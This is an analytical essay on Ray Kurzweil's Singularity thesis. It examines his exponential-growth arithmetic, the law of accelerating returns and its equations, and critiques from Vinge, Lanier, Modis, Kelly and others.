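# Kurzweil's Singularity Thesis: What Exponential Growth Shows About Machine Intelligence, and What It Leaves Undefined

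## What Kurzweil claims, and his argument in five premises

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has argued since the late 1980s that machines will reach and then surpass human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. His argument starts from the price-performance of computing, which is the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money buys. By his count, it has grown exponentially for more than a hundred years, and he expects this to continue. He concludes that artificial intelligence (AI) will match people by 2029 and that a much larger transformation, the Singularity, will follow around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed".

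### The texts and the two dates

Kurzweil came to forecasting through his own products, which include systems for text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis. He recalls realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when engineers can get them to work. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications improve so he could design for the machines that would exist a few years later. He joined Google in 2012.

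The thesis took shape over five texts. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ends by predicting machine intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence before 2050. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) changed the prediction to a specific year, 2029. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gave a mathematical model of the growth law behind the forecast. This law holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The 2005 book made the full case. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeated both dates and said that the world had "kept on schedule".

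Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil takes a valid pass to mean that the machine has a human-level command of language and commonsense reasoning.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is as much about people as about machines. He predicts that engineers will connect the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people with this connection will have extended their minds millions of times over. A statement in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) puts the factor at a billion. Neither figure comes with a unit for intelligence. The merger is still central to how Kurzweil talks about the subject. Asked in Fortune's *Will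 AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) whether people should merge their brains with AI, he said in part, "It's who we are. We expand how we think."

### Three ideas that share a name

Writers before Kurzweil used the word "singularity", or something close to it, for ideas that do not imply one another.

The oldest sense of "singularity" is about the pace of progress. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Kurzweil cites the same remark and reads it as a claim that progress is exponential. But Ulam described only accelerating progress, which need not be exponential. A quantity that grows with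 the square of time also accelerates, and any exponential eventually becomes far larger.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, was concerned with prediction. He argued that once technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence, the world reaches a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". These entities might be computers, networks, people closely coupled to machines, or biologically enhanced people. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, but that without superhuman minds there would be a glut of technical riches and no Singularity in Vinge's own sense. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

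In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected that once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, such machines would design all the later ones. In the passage that Vinge reprints, Good reasons that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This mechanism does not depend on a trend line, and would work whether progress was slow or fast, provided somebody built the first machine.

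Kurzweil's 2005 book combines all three ideas. He describes the Singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, grants that it is hard to see beyond, and expects machines to redesign themselves in an ever-faster cycle. But he rejects the infinity that the word suggests. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. If technology grew like 1/(2045 − t), where t is the calendar year, it would pass every finite level before 2045, which is called finite-time growth. Exponential growth, however steep, has a finite value at every date.

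The metaphor therefore needed a different basis, and Kurzweil (2006) gave one in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which light cannot escape. Nothing is infinite at the event horizon, but an observer outside has great trouble finding out what happens inside.

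This horizon is weaker than Vinge's, and it has to be for Kurzweil to make forecasts beyond it. If every model fails once superhuman intelligence arrives, so does the model that extends computing curves into the 2040s. Kurzweil extends them even further, and expects nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. He argues that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life beyond the horizon. That may be so, but readers can then ask what evidence supports those statements, as they would for any forecast.

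Other people have meanwhile gone back to using "singularity" in a sense closer to von Neumann's. According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, leaders in Silicon Valley now hold that we have already passed a turning point, and that AI is driving change faster than humans can keep up. Someone can accept that claim and still reject the merger Kurzweil predicts for 2045.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic plot

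A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in equal stretches of time. Its growth rate is usually given as a doubling time, T. If the quantity starts at P₀, then after t years it is P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose $1,000 buys a million calculations per second today, and that number doubles every two years. The table compares this with linear growth, which adds the same amount every year, here half a million.

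| Years from now | Linear growth | Doubling every two years | Power of ten of the doubling quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 6.0 |
| 10 | 6 million | 32 million | 7.5 |
| 20 | 11 million | 1 billion | 9.0 |
| 30 | 16 million | 33 billion | 10.5 |
| 40 | 21 million | 1 trillion | 12.0 |

A logarithmic plot shows the last column of the table. Equal distances up its vertical axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from a million to ten million is as tall as the step from a billion to ten billion. The exponents in the table rise by 1.5 every decade, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Anyone can extend that line to estimate when 1,000 dollars will buy a given amount of computation. Kurzweil gets most of his dates this way.

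On an ordinary plot the same numbers look flat for a long time and then shoot up. Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve" and wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach it. But an exponential has no knee, because the bend's apparent position depends on how many years are plotted. In a plot of the table's first twenty years, the bend seems to come in the last few. In a plot of forty years, those same values lie flat along the bottom and the bend appears near year 36. Replying to Kelly, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and shifted his emphasis from the curve's shape to its consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the later doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed ordinary life.

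That is a reasonable answer, but if what matters is the level at which growth starts to transform the world, someone has to specify that level, because the curve doesn't show what it is.

In the same reply, Kurzweil limits which straight lines a forecaster may extend. The 2005 book's well-known chart plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on two logarithmic axes, and the points fall roughly on a line. Kurzweil calls extending that line "utterly invalid" and says the chart shows only that change has sped up. He allows a forecaster to extend a line only if time is on a linear scale, and only after checking that technologies exist to carry the growth further.

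The calculation behind 2045 shows how much a date depends on the chosen level of computing power and its rate of growth. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, sets out the steps. In Kurzweil's calculation, 1,000 dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world will by then spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, or a billion times 1,000 dollars, so each year's new hardware will perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil assigns that capacity to all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil places the Singularity at that point. He rules out the early 2030s because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough.

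AI Impacts finds it unclear why the rupture should come with a billionfold excess rather than at parity, and the calculation does not explain it. The 2045 date also depends on growth whose rate itself keeps growing, which Kurzweil calls double exponential. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires an average doubling time of five or six months. In 2024 Kurzweil gave the current doubling time as about sixteen months. With ordinary exponential growth at that pace, thirty doublings would take forty years, which moves the date to the 2070s.

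### The argument as five premises

Summaries of Kurzweil tend to combine several claims. The economist John Quiggin reviewed the 2005 book when it came out and republished the review in October 2026. The review, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), treats progress in microelectronics and in software as a single component of the argument, with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to it. Kurzweil keeps hardware and software apart, and it is useful to divide the argument further. The numbering below is not his, but the first chapter of the 2005 book contains a counterpart to each item.

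1. The price-performance of computing grows exponentially and will go on doing so.
2. A human brain has a definite computing capacity, and cheap hardware will reach it at a date one can calculate.
3. The software that turns such hardware into intelligence will exist by then.
4. "Human-level intelligence" names a definite level, which a machine can reach and pass.
5. Machines past that level improve themselves, and intelligence soars.

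The forecast for 2029 depends on the first four premises, and the forecast for 2045 also depends on the fifth, or at least on the billionfold threshold that stands in for it.

Growth curves are directly relevant to the claim about price-performance. Kurzweil's 2001 essay plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and in 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation. This is strong evidence of sustained exponential growth, but the growth is slower than the doubling "about every year" in the 2005 book, which would have given a factor of about 260,000 over eighteen years. Past growth also supports only half of the premise. The other half, that the growth will continue, rests on the theory that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits.

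In Kurzweil's claim about the brain, the curve converts an amount of computation into a year, but the amount has to come from neuroscience. In 2001 he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected 1,000 dollars to buy that much around 2023. He added that an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. The arithmetic supports this, since a hundredfold error amounts to fewer than seven doublings. But if calculations per second are the wrong measure of what a brain does, moving the date along the curve will not correct the error.

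Kurzweil is more careful about software than his reputation suggests. He writes that sufficient hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and that the organisation of those resources matters too. In 2005 he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, with much of the insight coming from study of the brain. He had growth curves for this too, since the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. But such curves measure data about the brain, while the premise is about understanding it. AI Impacts points out that the book never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware, or expresses it in years, so a reader cannot tell whether the software will be ready when the hardware is.

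Vinge drew a different conclusion from similar trends. He thought that devising the software would probably involve many false starts. If so, he wrote, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. On that view, the year hardware matches the brain is closer to an earliest date for such machines than to a forecast of when they will arrive.

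Growth curves can't settle whether human-level intelligence is a definite level, because that depends on what the phrase means, and Kurzweil has given it more than one meaning. In the 2001 essay, human levels of capability include musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving physically through the world and responding properly to emotion. The test he chose for 2029 is a typed conversation, which a machine could pass without being able to move. In 2024 Kurzweil observed that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away. By the time a machine matches people in conversation, then, it is already far above them in other abilities, so it is hard to say when it reached the human level.

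The last premise covers two processes that are easy to confuse, machines surpassing people and machines improving themselves. Kurzweil argues that once a computer reaches human-level intelligence, "it will necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy a learned skill in seconds, run faster than neurons and remember without error. Those advantages would put a machine ahead of people without making it any better at improving itself. The feedback cycle, in which machines with access to their own source code design their successors, is Good's idea, and it needs a separate argument about whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The price-performance record doesn't show which, since human engineers, with steadily better tools, designed all 49 of the machines on the 2001 chart.

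## The law of accelerating returns and its mathematics

The first premise, that computing will keep getting exponentially cheaper, rests on the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil offers the law as an explanation of the past trend rather than just a record of it, and therefore as a reason to expect the trend to continue. He also expressed the law as a set of equations, so anyone can check what follows from it.

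### Feedback, money and a chain of S-curves

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil states that the "rate of progress of an evolutionary process increases exponentially over time" and attributes this to positive feedback from one stage to the next. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law*, gives the example of computers. Engineers drew the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design new ones on workstations that work out many of the details.

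A second feedback works through money. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into developing it, and Kurzweil argues that this makes the growth rate itself grow. He applies the same reasoning to biological evolution and treats technology as its continuation. In the 2024 book, he states the law more narrowly, as one about information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper.

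Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can grow like this for ever. Each paradigm, his word for a method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a limit. A standard equation for such a curve is dX/dt = rX(K − X), where K is the limit. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies this equation with X as knowledge. While X is far below K, K − X hardly changes and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K, K − X shrinks towards zero and growth stops. In Kurzweil's account, a new paradigm takes over at about that point, and the S-curves join into one long exponential.

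He counts five paradigms in computing:

- electromechanical calculators, as in the 1890 US census
- relay machines, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
- separate transistors, as in the machines behind the first space launches
- integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law

In 2001, Kurzweil expected the fifth computing paradigm, integrated circuits, to reach its limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. Across all five paradigms, he found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The 49 machines he plotted on a logarithmic scale therefore formed an upward curve.

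Successive S-curves combine into an exponential only if each new one arrives at the right time and is big enough. If a new paradigm arrives every twenty years and raises the limit a thousandfold each time, the combined curve doubles about every two years. But if one paradigm raises the limit a thousandfold, the next a hundredfold and the one after that tenfold, growth slows even though a new paradigm still arrives every twenty years.

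Kurzweil explains why new paradigms replace old ones. When a paradigm matures, research money moves to the alternatives, and the next paradigm is usually already in use in some niche. By about 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. But this doesn't explain why the new paradigm's limit should be higher than the old one's by any particular factor. For that, Kurzweil relies on the record of the five paradigms in his data.

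### Knowledge, computing power and spending

The essay's model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = C₁ · W

dW/dt = C₂ · V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = k · W, where k = C₁ · C₂. Knowledge then grows at a constant percentage rate, following W = W₀ · e^(kt), where W₀ is the stock of knowledge at the start. Computing power grows at the same percentage rate.

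In the essay, Kurzweil defines W as all the knowledge accumulated since time zero, so it starts at zero. Zero knowledge gives zero computing power, which produces no new knowledge, so W stays at zero forever. For the model to produce any growth, W must start above zero.

This gives ordinary exponential growth, but Kurzweil's data seemed to show the growth rate itself rising. He therefore added N, the world's spending on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate g. Measured in multiples of its starting level, N = e^(gt). New knowledge now depends on how much computing power the world has in total, which is N times V:

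dW/dt = C₂ · N · V = k · e^(gt) · W

Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge, k · e^(gt), which rises along with spending. Adding up that growth from time zero to time t gives

W = W₀ · exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where exp[x] is another way of writing e^x. This is a double exponential, because the exponent itself contains an exponential.

In 2001 Kurzweil printed a different solution, (a^(bt))^(ct), which he calls a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals a^(bct²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, while a double exponential's growth rate itself grows exponentially. The rate in Kurzweil's formula doubles between year 50 and year 100, but rises by only half in the next fifty years and by a third in the fifty after that. His formula would be correct if spending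 on computing grew linearly, starting from zero.

Sandberg repeated the error when reviewing the model eight years later, giving exp(Ct²) as its solution and calling it double exponential. Kurzweil had by then corrected it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, which gives a true double exponential, W₀ · exp[(k/g) · e^(gt)] in the notation used here. This formula omits the "− 1", so its W₀ is a scaling constant rather than the initial stock of knowledge, but it has the right shape. The error never affected Kurzweil's dates, because they come from a separate formula.

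### The curve fitted to the twentieth century

Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines, and gave it in both 2001 and 2005:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power zero, which gives 1, so the overall exponent is 6 × 1 − 11 = −5. In 2000 it is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the same curve.

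| Year | Power of ten | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5 | one every 28 hours | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |

The formula reproduces the doubling times that Kurzweil reports. Its value doubles every 2.8 years on average between 1910 and 1950, and every two years between 1950 and 1966. The comparison is less direct after 2000 because, as Kurzweil notes, his figures from then on count the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. He equates this difference with about six years of progress, but the formula has no jump where the unit changes.

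The formula has the same form as the model, but it is hard to see the model's mechanism in it. In the equations, g is the growth rate of spending, which the fitted curve sets at a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2 percent a year. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil puts the resources going into computing at about a trillion dollars a year. At 1.2 percent growth, the world would already have been spending about $300 billion a year a century earlier, when the industry consisted of tabulating machines and desk calculators. Spending must have grown far faster than that. A defender of the model could answer that extra money brings diminishing returns, so fast growth in spending has the effect of slow growth. That's plausible, but it means abandoning the assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to total computing power.

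The formula also doesn't match the calculation behind the 2045 date, although both are in the 2005 book. In that calculation, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. The formula reaches 10¹⁷ in 2026 and 10²⁶ only towards the end of 2048, so the same increase takes almost 23 years instead of little more than a decade.

Kurzweil's 2024 chart no longer shows the second level of growth, the upward bend that he had added N to the model to explain. He describes the chart's long-term trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. The formula implies a 220,000-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the 11,200-fold gain he reports.

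### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil applies the law to technology as a whole, with a much longer doubling time. In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring around 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and that the first 100 years' worth would take 25 calendar years.

The arithmetic is easy to check. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per year, then t years later it is 2^(t/10). Adding this up over a century gives

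(10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14.43 × 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The same sum puts a century's worth of progress at about 30 years. After 25 years the total is only 67.

Both of Kurzweil's figures can be reproduced by counting each decade at the rate reached at its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. By the same method, 25 years give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. Kurzweil adds that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise the total, but he gives no rate for that.

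Kurzweil's comparison between centuries still holds after the correction. He equates the twentieth century's progress with about twenty years at the rate of 2000, while the continuous sum gives 14.4 years. By either method, the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, because the rate doubles ten times between any decade and its counterpart a century later. The ten-year doubling still needs explaining, including what exactly doubles.

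Other people have changed the claim in restating it. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, says the next hundred years will bring changes equivalent to "the last 20,000 years". That is far less than 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate has always doubled every decade, all of history before 2000 adds up to less than fifteen years of progress at the 2000 rate.

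In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess starts from a passage in Kurzweil's 2005 book that predicts another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in only seven. Bess keeps halving the interval. After fifteen cycles, some 27 years on, all the change of the twentieth century fits into about eight hours, which he calls absurd. But intervals that halve without end add up to 28 years, so this growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's wording invites the misreading, but the rule he states is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, successive twenty-year portions of progress take 12.5 years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. The twentieth century's change would also eventually fit into eight hours, though not until the 2140s.

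*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, disputes the doubling time. Doubling every ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much progress as everything from a million years BC to 1992, which the post concludes "just can't be right". Kurzweil could reply that doubling times were longer in the distant past, which would give earlier history a larger share of total progress. That reply helps less with recent history, because if the rate of progress doubled every decade through the twentieth century, the 1990s alone saw more progress than the previous ninety years, which included aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and moon landings.

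It's hard to say whether that is false, because a "year of progress" has no unit. Kurzweil's theoretical quantity is order, which he defines in the 2004 text as "information that fits a purpose" and measures by how well the information fits. The purpose is survival for living things and making money for a share-trading program. This measure can work within one purpose, but a rate of progress for all technology would require adding the improvement in a vaccine to the improvement in a trading program, and he gives no way to do that.

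His more practical evidence is the time that inventions take to spread. A thousand years ago, he writes, something like the printing press took about a century to come into wide use, whereas mobile phones and the web took a few years. The speed of adoption can be measured, but it depends on wealth, advertising and existing networks as well as on how good the invention is. An essay quoted in the comments at Econlib (2005), an economics website, proposes a stricter reading, which has the advantage that it could fail a test. If innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. US productivity outside farming grew by 1.6 percent a year from 1960 to 1992, so two more doublings would take it to 6.4 percent.

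Computing power can't serve as the unit of progress either, at least by Kurzweil's own figures. In 2001 he estimated that the price-performance of computing doubled every year and the rate of overall progress doubled every ten years. Over a decade, then, computing would improve about a thousandfold while the rate of progress only doubled. If that relation holds, we can infer much less from a computing curve about how fast the world changes than its steepness suggests.

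### How much depends on exact proportion

In the basic model, knowledge grows in exact proportion to the knowledge that already exists. To see how much depends on this, replace proportion with a power p:

dx/dt = k · x^p

Here x can be knowledge, technology or anything else that feeds its own growth. If p = 1, doubling x doubles the rate at which x increases, and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling x less than doubles that rate, perhaps because the easy discoveries come first. If p is above 1, doubling x more than doubles the rate.

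For p = 1/2, the solution is x = (√x₀ + kt/2)², where x₀ is the starting value, so x keeps growing forever but only about as fast as the square of time. For p = 2, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·x₀), when the denominator reaches zero. In the table, x starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so all three versions initially grow at 10 percent a year.

| Years | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
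|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | – |
| 100 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

After five years the first two columns agree to one decimal place. After a century they differ by a factor of about 600.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for powers just above 1 and found that growth still becomes infinite at a finite time, which moves later as p approaches 1. On the table's assumptions, this happens after 100 years for p = 1.1 and after 1,000 years for p = 1.01. A short record would not distinguish such growth from a plain exponential. After ten years, growth with p = 1.1 has reached 2.87, against 2.72 for the exponential, and few historical series of computer prices are accurate enough to tell those apart.

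Kurzweil gets p = 1 by assuming that V is proportional to W, which he calls conservative. He points out that independent innovations multiply one another's effects, so computing power should grow faster than knowledge. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already tried that assumption, with V = exp(W), and got infinity at a finite date. He weakened the assumption several times, but the infinity disappeared only at V = W, so Kurzweil's conservative assumption also keeps his model finite.

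Moravec also thought exp(W) was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes more computation. If these drawbacks are large enough, p could fall below 1. Kurzweil's remark about multiplying innovations is an argument against that, but he doesn't estimate how the multiplying and the drawbacks balance.

Spending raises the same difficulty. In Kurzweil's equations, spending (N) grows exponentially, independently of knowledge (W). Yet he words the law so that people put in more resources because the technology has become more effective, and his appendix attributes economic growth to the growing power of technology. Sandberg finds it unclear why N should not then depend on W. If N is proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = k · W², and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens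 if N is proportional to any other positive power of W, later for powers below 1 and sooner for powers above 1. Kurzweil rejects this kind of singularity, but his equations produce it when they include the second feedback as he describes it in words.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil rejects the idea that knowledge could become infinite in a finite time. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he says the trends so far match a double exponential. But the argument from finite resources would also rule out an exponential that continues forever, and Kurzweil is willing to use one while the limits are far away. Sandberg draws a comparison with gravity, where the equations of Newton and Einstein also contain infinities, which physicists take as marking where a theory stops applying. Similarly, a model with p = 2 could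 describe growth well for decades before something outside the model intervened.

Kurzweil has a second route to the double exponential. He proposes dW/dt = W + W · ln W, in which the logarithm makes growth slightly faster than proportional to W. He justifies this by analogy with networks. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. He assumes that this value grows like the logarithm of the number of users, so a network with n users is worth n · log n in total. He thinks the better-known estimate of n², by the Ethernet inventor Bob Metcalfe, is too high. Replacing W · ln W with W² in the equation would again make W infinite at a finite date.

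However, an argument about what a network is worth to its users doesn't establish how fast engineers make discoveries. The result also depends on the exact form of the equation. Moravec found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, which stays finite, but squaring the logarithm makes x infinite in finite time. Kurzweil needs growth that is faster than an ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time, and the network analogy is weak support for the claim that knowledge grows at exactly such a rate.

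More data of the kind Kurzweil collected might not show whether growth will stay exponential. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, models a period in which human engineers of constant ability improve AI, then one in which AI takes over their work. Growth is exponential in the first period. In the second it can stay exponential, become double exponential or reach infinity in finite time, depending on how progress responds to the engineer's ability. Kendiukhov notes that while that ability is constant, any of these responses can fit today's growth rate with a suitable choice of the parameter k.

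## Whether the exponential trends are real and whether they last

Kurzweil supports his growth law with charts of historical milestones, from the first cells to the computer, and charts of how much computation a fixed sum buys. His critics have mostly attacked the milestone charts, but his predicted dates depend on the price of computation. There are now 25 more years of data to compare with the formula he published in 2001.

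### Choosing the points

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. Lanier used space exploration to show how easy this is. A pessimist could plot a decline from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the Mars missions that had recently failed, and opponents of NASA's budget had argued from such a decline. Choosing points can also produce an accelerating curve. Lanier lists 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements of the 1960s, which come closer and closer together. As a child he had felt that this progress was heading for a singularity in about 1969.

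One of Kurzweil's slides began with the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal groups more than 500 million years ago, and ended with modern technology, "as if these were all of a kind". In such charts, the height of a point is usually the time until the next milestone, so it depends on what the chart's maker counts as a milestone. A biologist who counted every new animal group separately would find much shorter gaps in the distant past.

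Lanier also objected that Kurzweil had stretched Moore's law back to mechanical calculators. That objection is weaker, because a relay machine and a modern chip both do arithmetic and can be compared by operations per second. Kurzweil did choose the 49 machines on his chart, but other researchers have compiled their own series. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* collects several, including one by the economist William Nordhaus and one by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts notes that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's chart seems to be mislabelled, since its values differ from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error would not change the growth rate, but it would shift any date read off the chart by decades.

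Kurzweil also chose which technologies to plot. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he left out the many that did not follow his law. Even within computing, whether the trend lasted depends on the measure. Processor clock speed, which he included, levelled off at a few gigahertz at about the time the book came out, but computation kept getting cheaper because engineers made chips do more calculations in parallel.

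Lanier used dinosaurs to show that a real exponential can stop. An evolutionary arms race made many animals of the period larger and larger, probably at an accelerating rate. A "Kurzweilosaurus" extrapolating from this trend might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. But the growth ended, evolution found no other way to continue it, and other arms races took its place. Kurzweil can answer that evolution went on to produce larger brains, but brain size is a different quantity from body size. His chain of S-curves depends on each new computing technology improving the same quantity, calculations per dollar, and innovation could continue just as fast while improving something else.

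### Modis's alternative curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis reached the opposite conclusion from data that Kurzweil had used. Modis had collected 302 milestones from about fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, from the big bang to the internet. Kurzweil plotted them in a central chart of his 2005 book. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis assumes that all 28 clusters are equally important, and that importance equals the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then

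ΔC = I/Δt

where I is the constant importance and Δt is the gap. Halving the gap doubles the change.

An exponential fits these values, but so does the rising side of a bell curve, which describes the growth rate of a quantity that follows an S-curve. Modis's bell curve peaks in the mid-1990s. The two fits are similar up to 2000, but the exponential then forecast the next milestone for 2009 and one every six days by 2022, while the bell curve forecast the next two for 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), Modis reported that none of the three milestones due by 2018 under the exponential had appeared.

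This is evidence against exponential growth in milestones, but Modis's own curve has not predicted well either. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI. He dates AI to 2023, ten years before the date his earlier curve predicted for the next milestone. The peak has also moved and now falls between the internet, which he dates to 1995, and AI.

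The slowdown in the new list depends on very few points. On Modis's dates, the first ten gaps shrink from 400,000 years to 103, each on average about 40 percent as long as the one before. The last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years, each on average about 65 percent as long as the one before. Modis recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the internet and should have been on his list. In the 2026 list, social media and AI are a single milestone. If Facebook's launch in 2004 were a separate milestone, the 28-year gap would split into 9 years and 19. The average would stay at about 65 percent, but the change that Modis's formula assigns to the internet would triple.

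Modis acknowledges that the data are weak. One of the timelines consists of his own guesses. He also considers whether milestones cluster near the present only because people remember recent events better, in which case there may have been no acceleration.

His argument is stronger when he explains why an exponential record can't rule out a nearby ceiling. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its limit, the exponential it first followed is higher than the curve by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 percent of the limit, the difference is only 15 percent, which nobody could see on a logarithmic chart covering fifteen powers of ten. A record that looks perfectly exponential is therefore compatible with a limit less than eight times the present level, or about three more doublings.

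But the S-curve doesn't reliably show where the limit is. Modis got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people when he fitted one to world population since the time of Christ, but around 9 billion when he used only the data since 1950. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent of people to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, and then to pause. By the mid-2020s about two thirds of the world's population was online. So we need to know about chips, money and energy, as well as the shape of the curve, to judge whether computing is near a limit.

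### What an exponential can date

Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, that no date on an exponential curve is special, because the point where the curve appears to bend depends on where the plot ends. He imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the curve in 1800 and concluding that the Singularity was about to happen, and someone in 3006 concluding the same.

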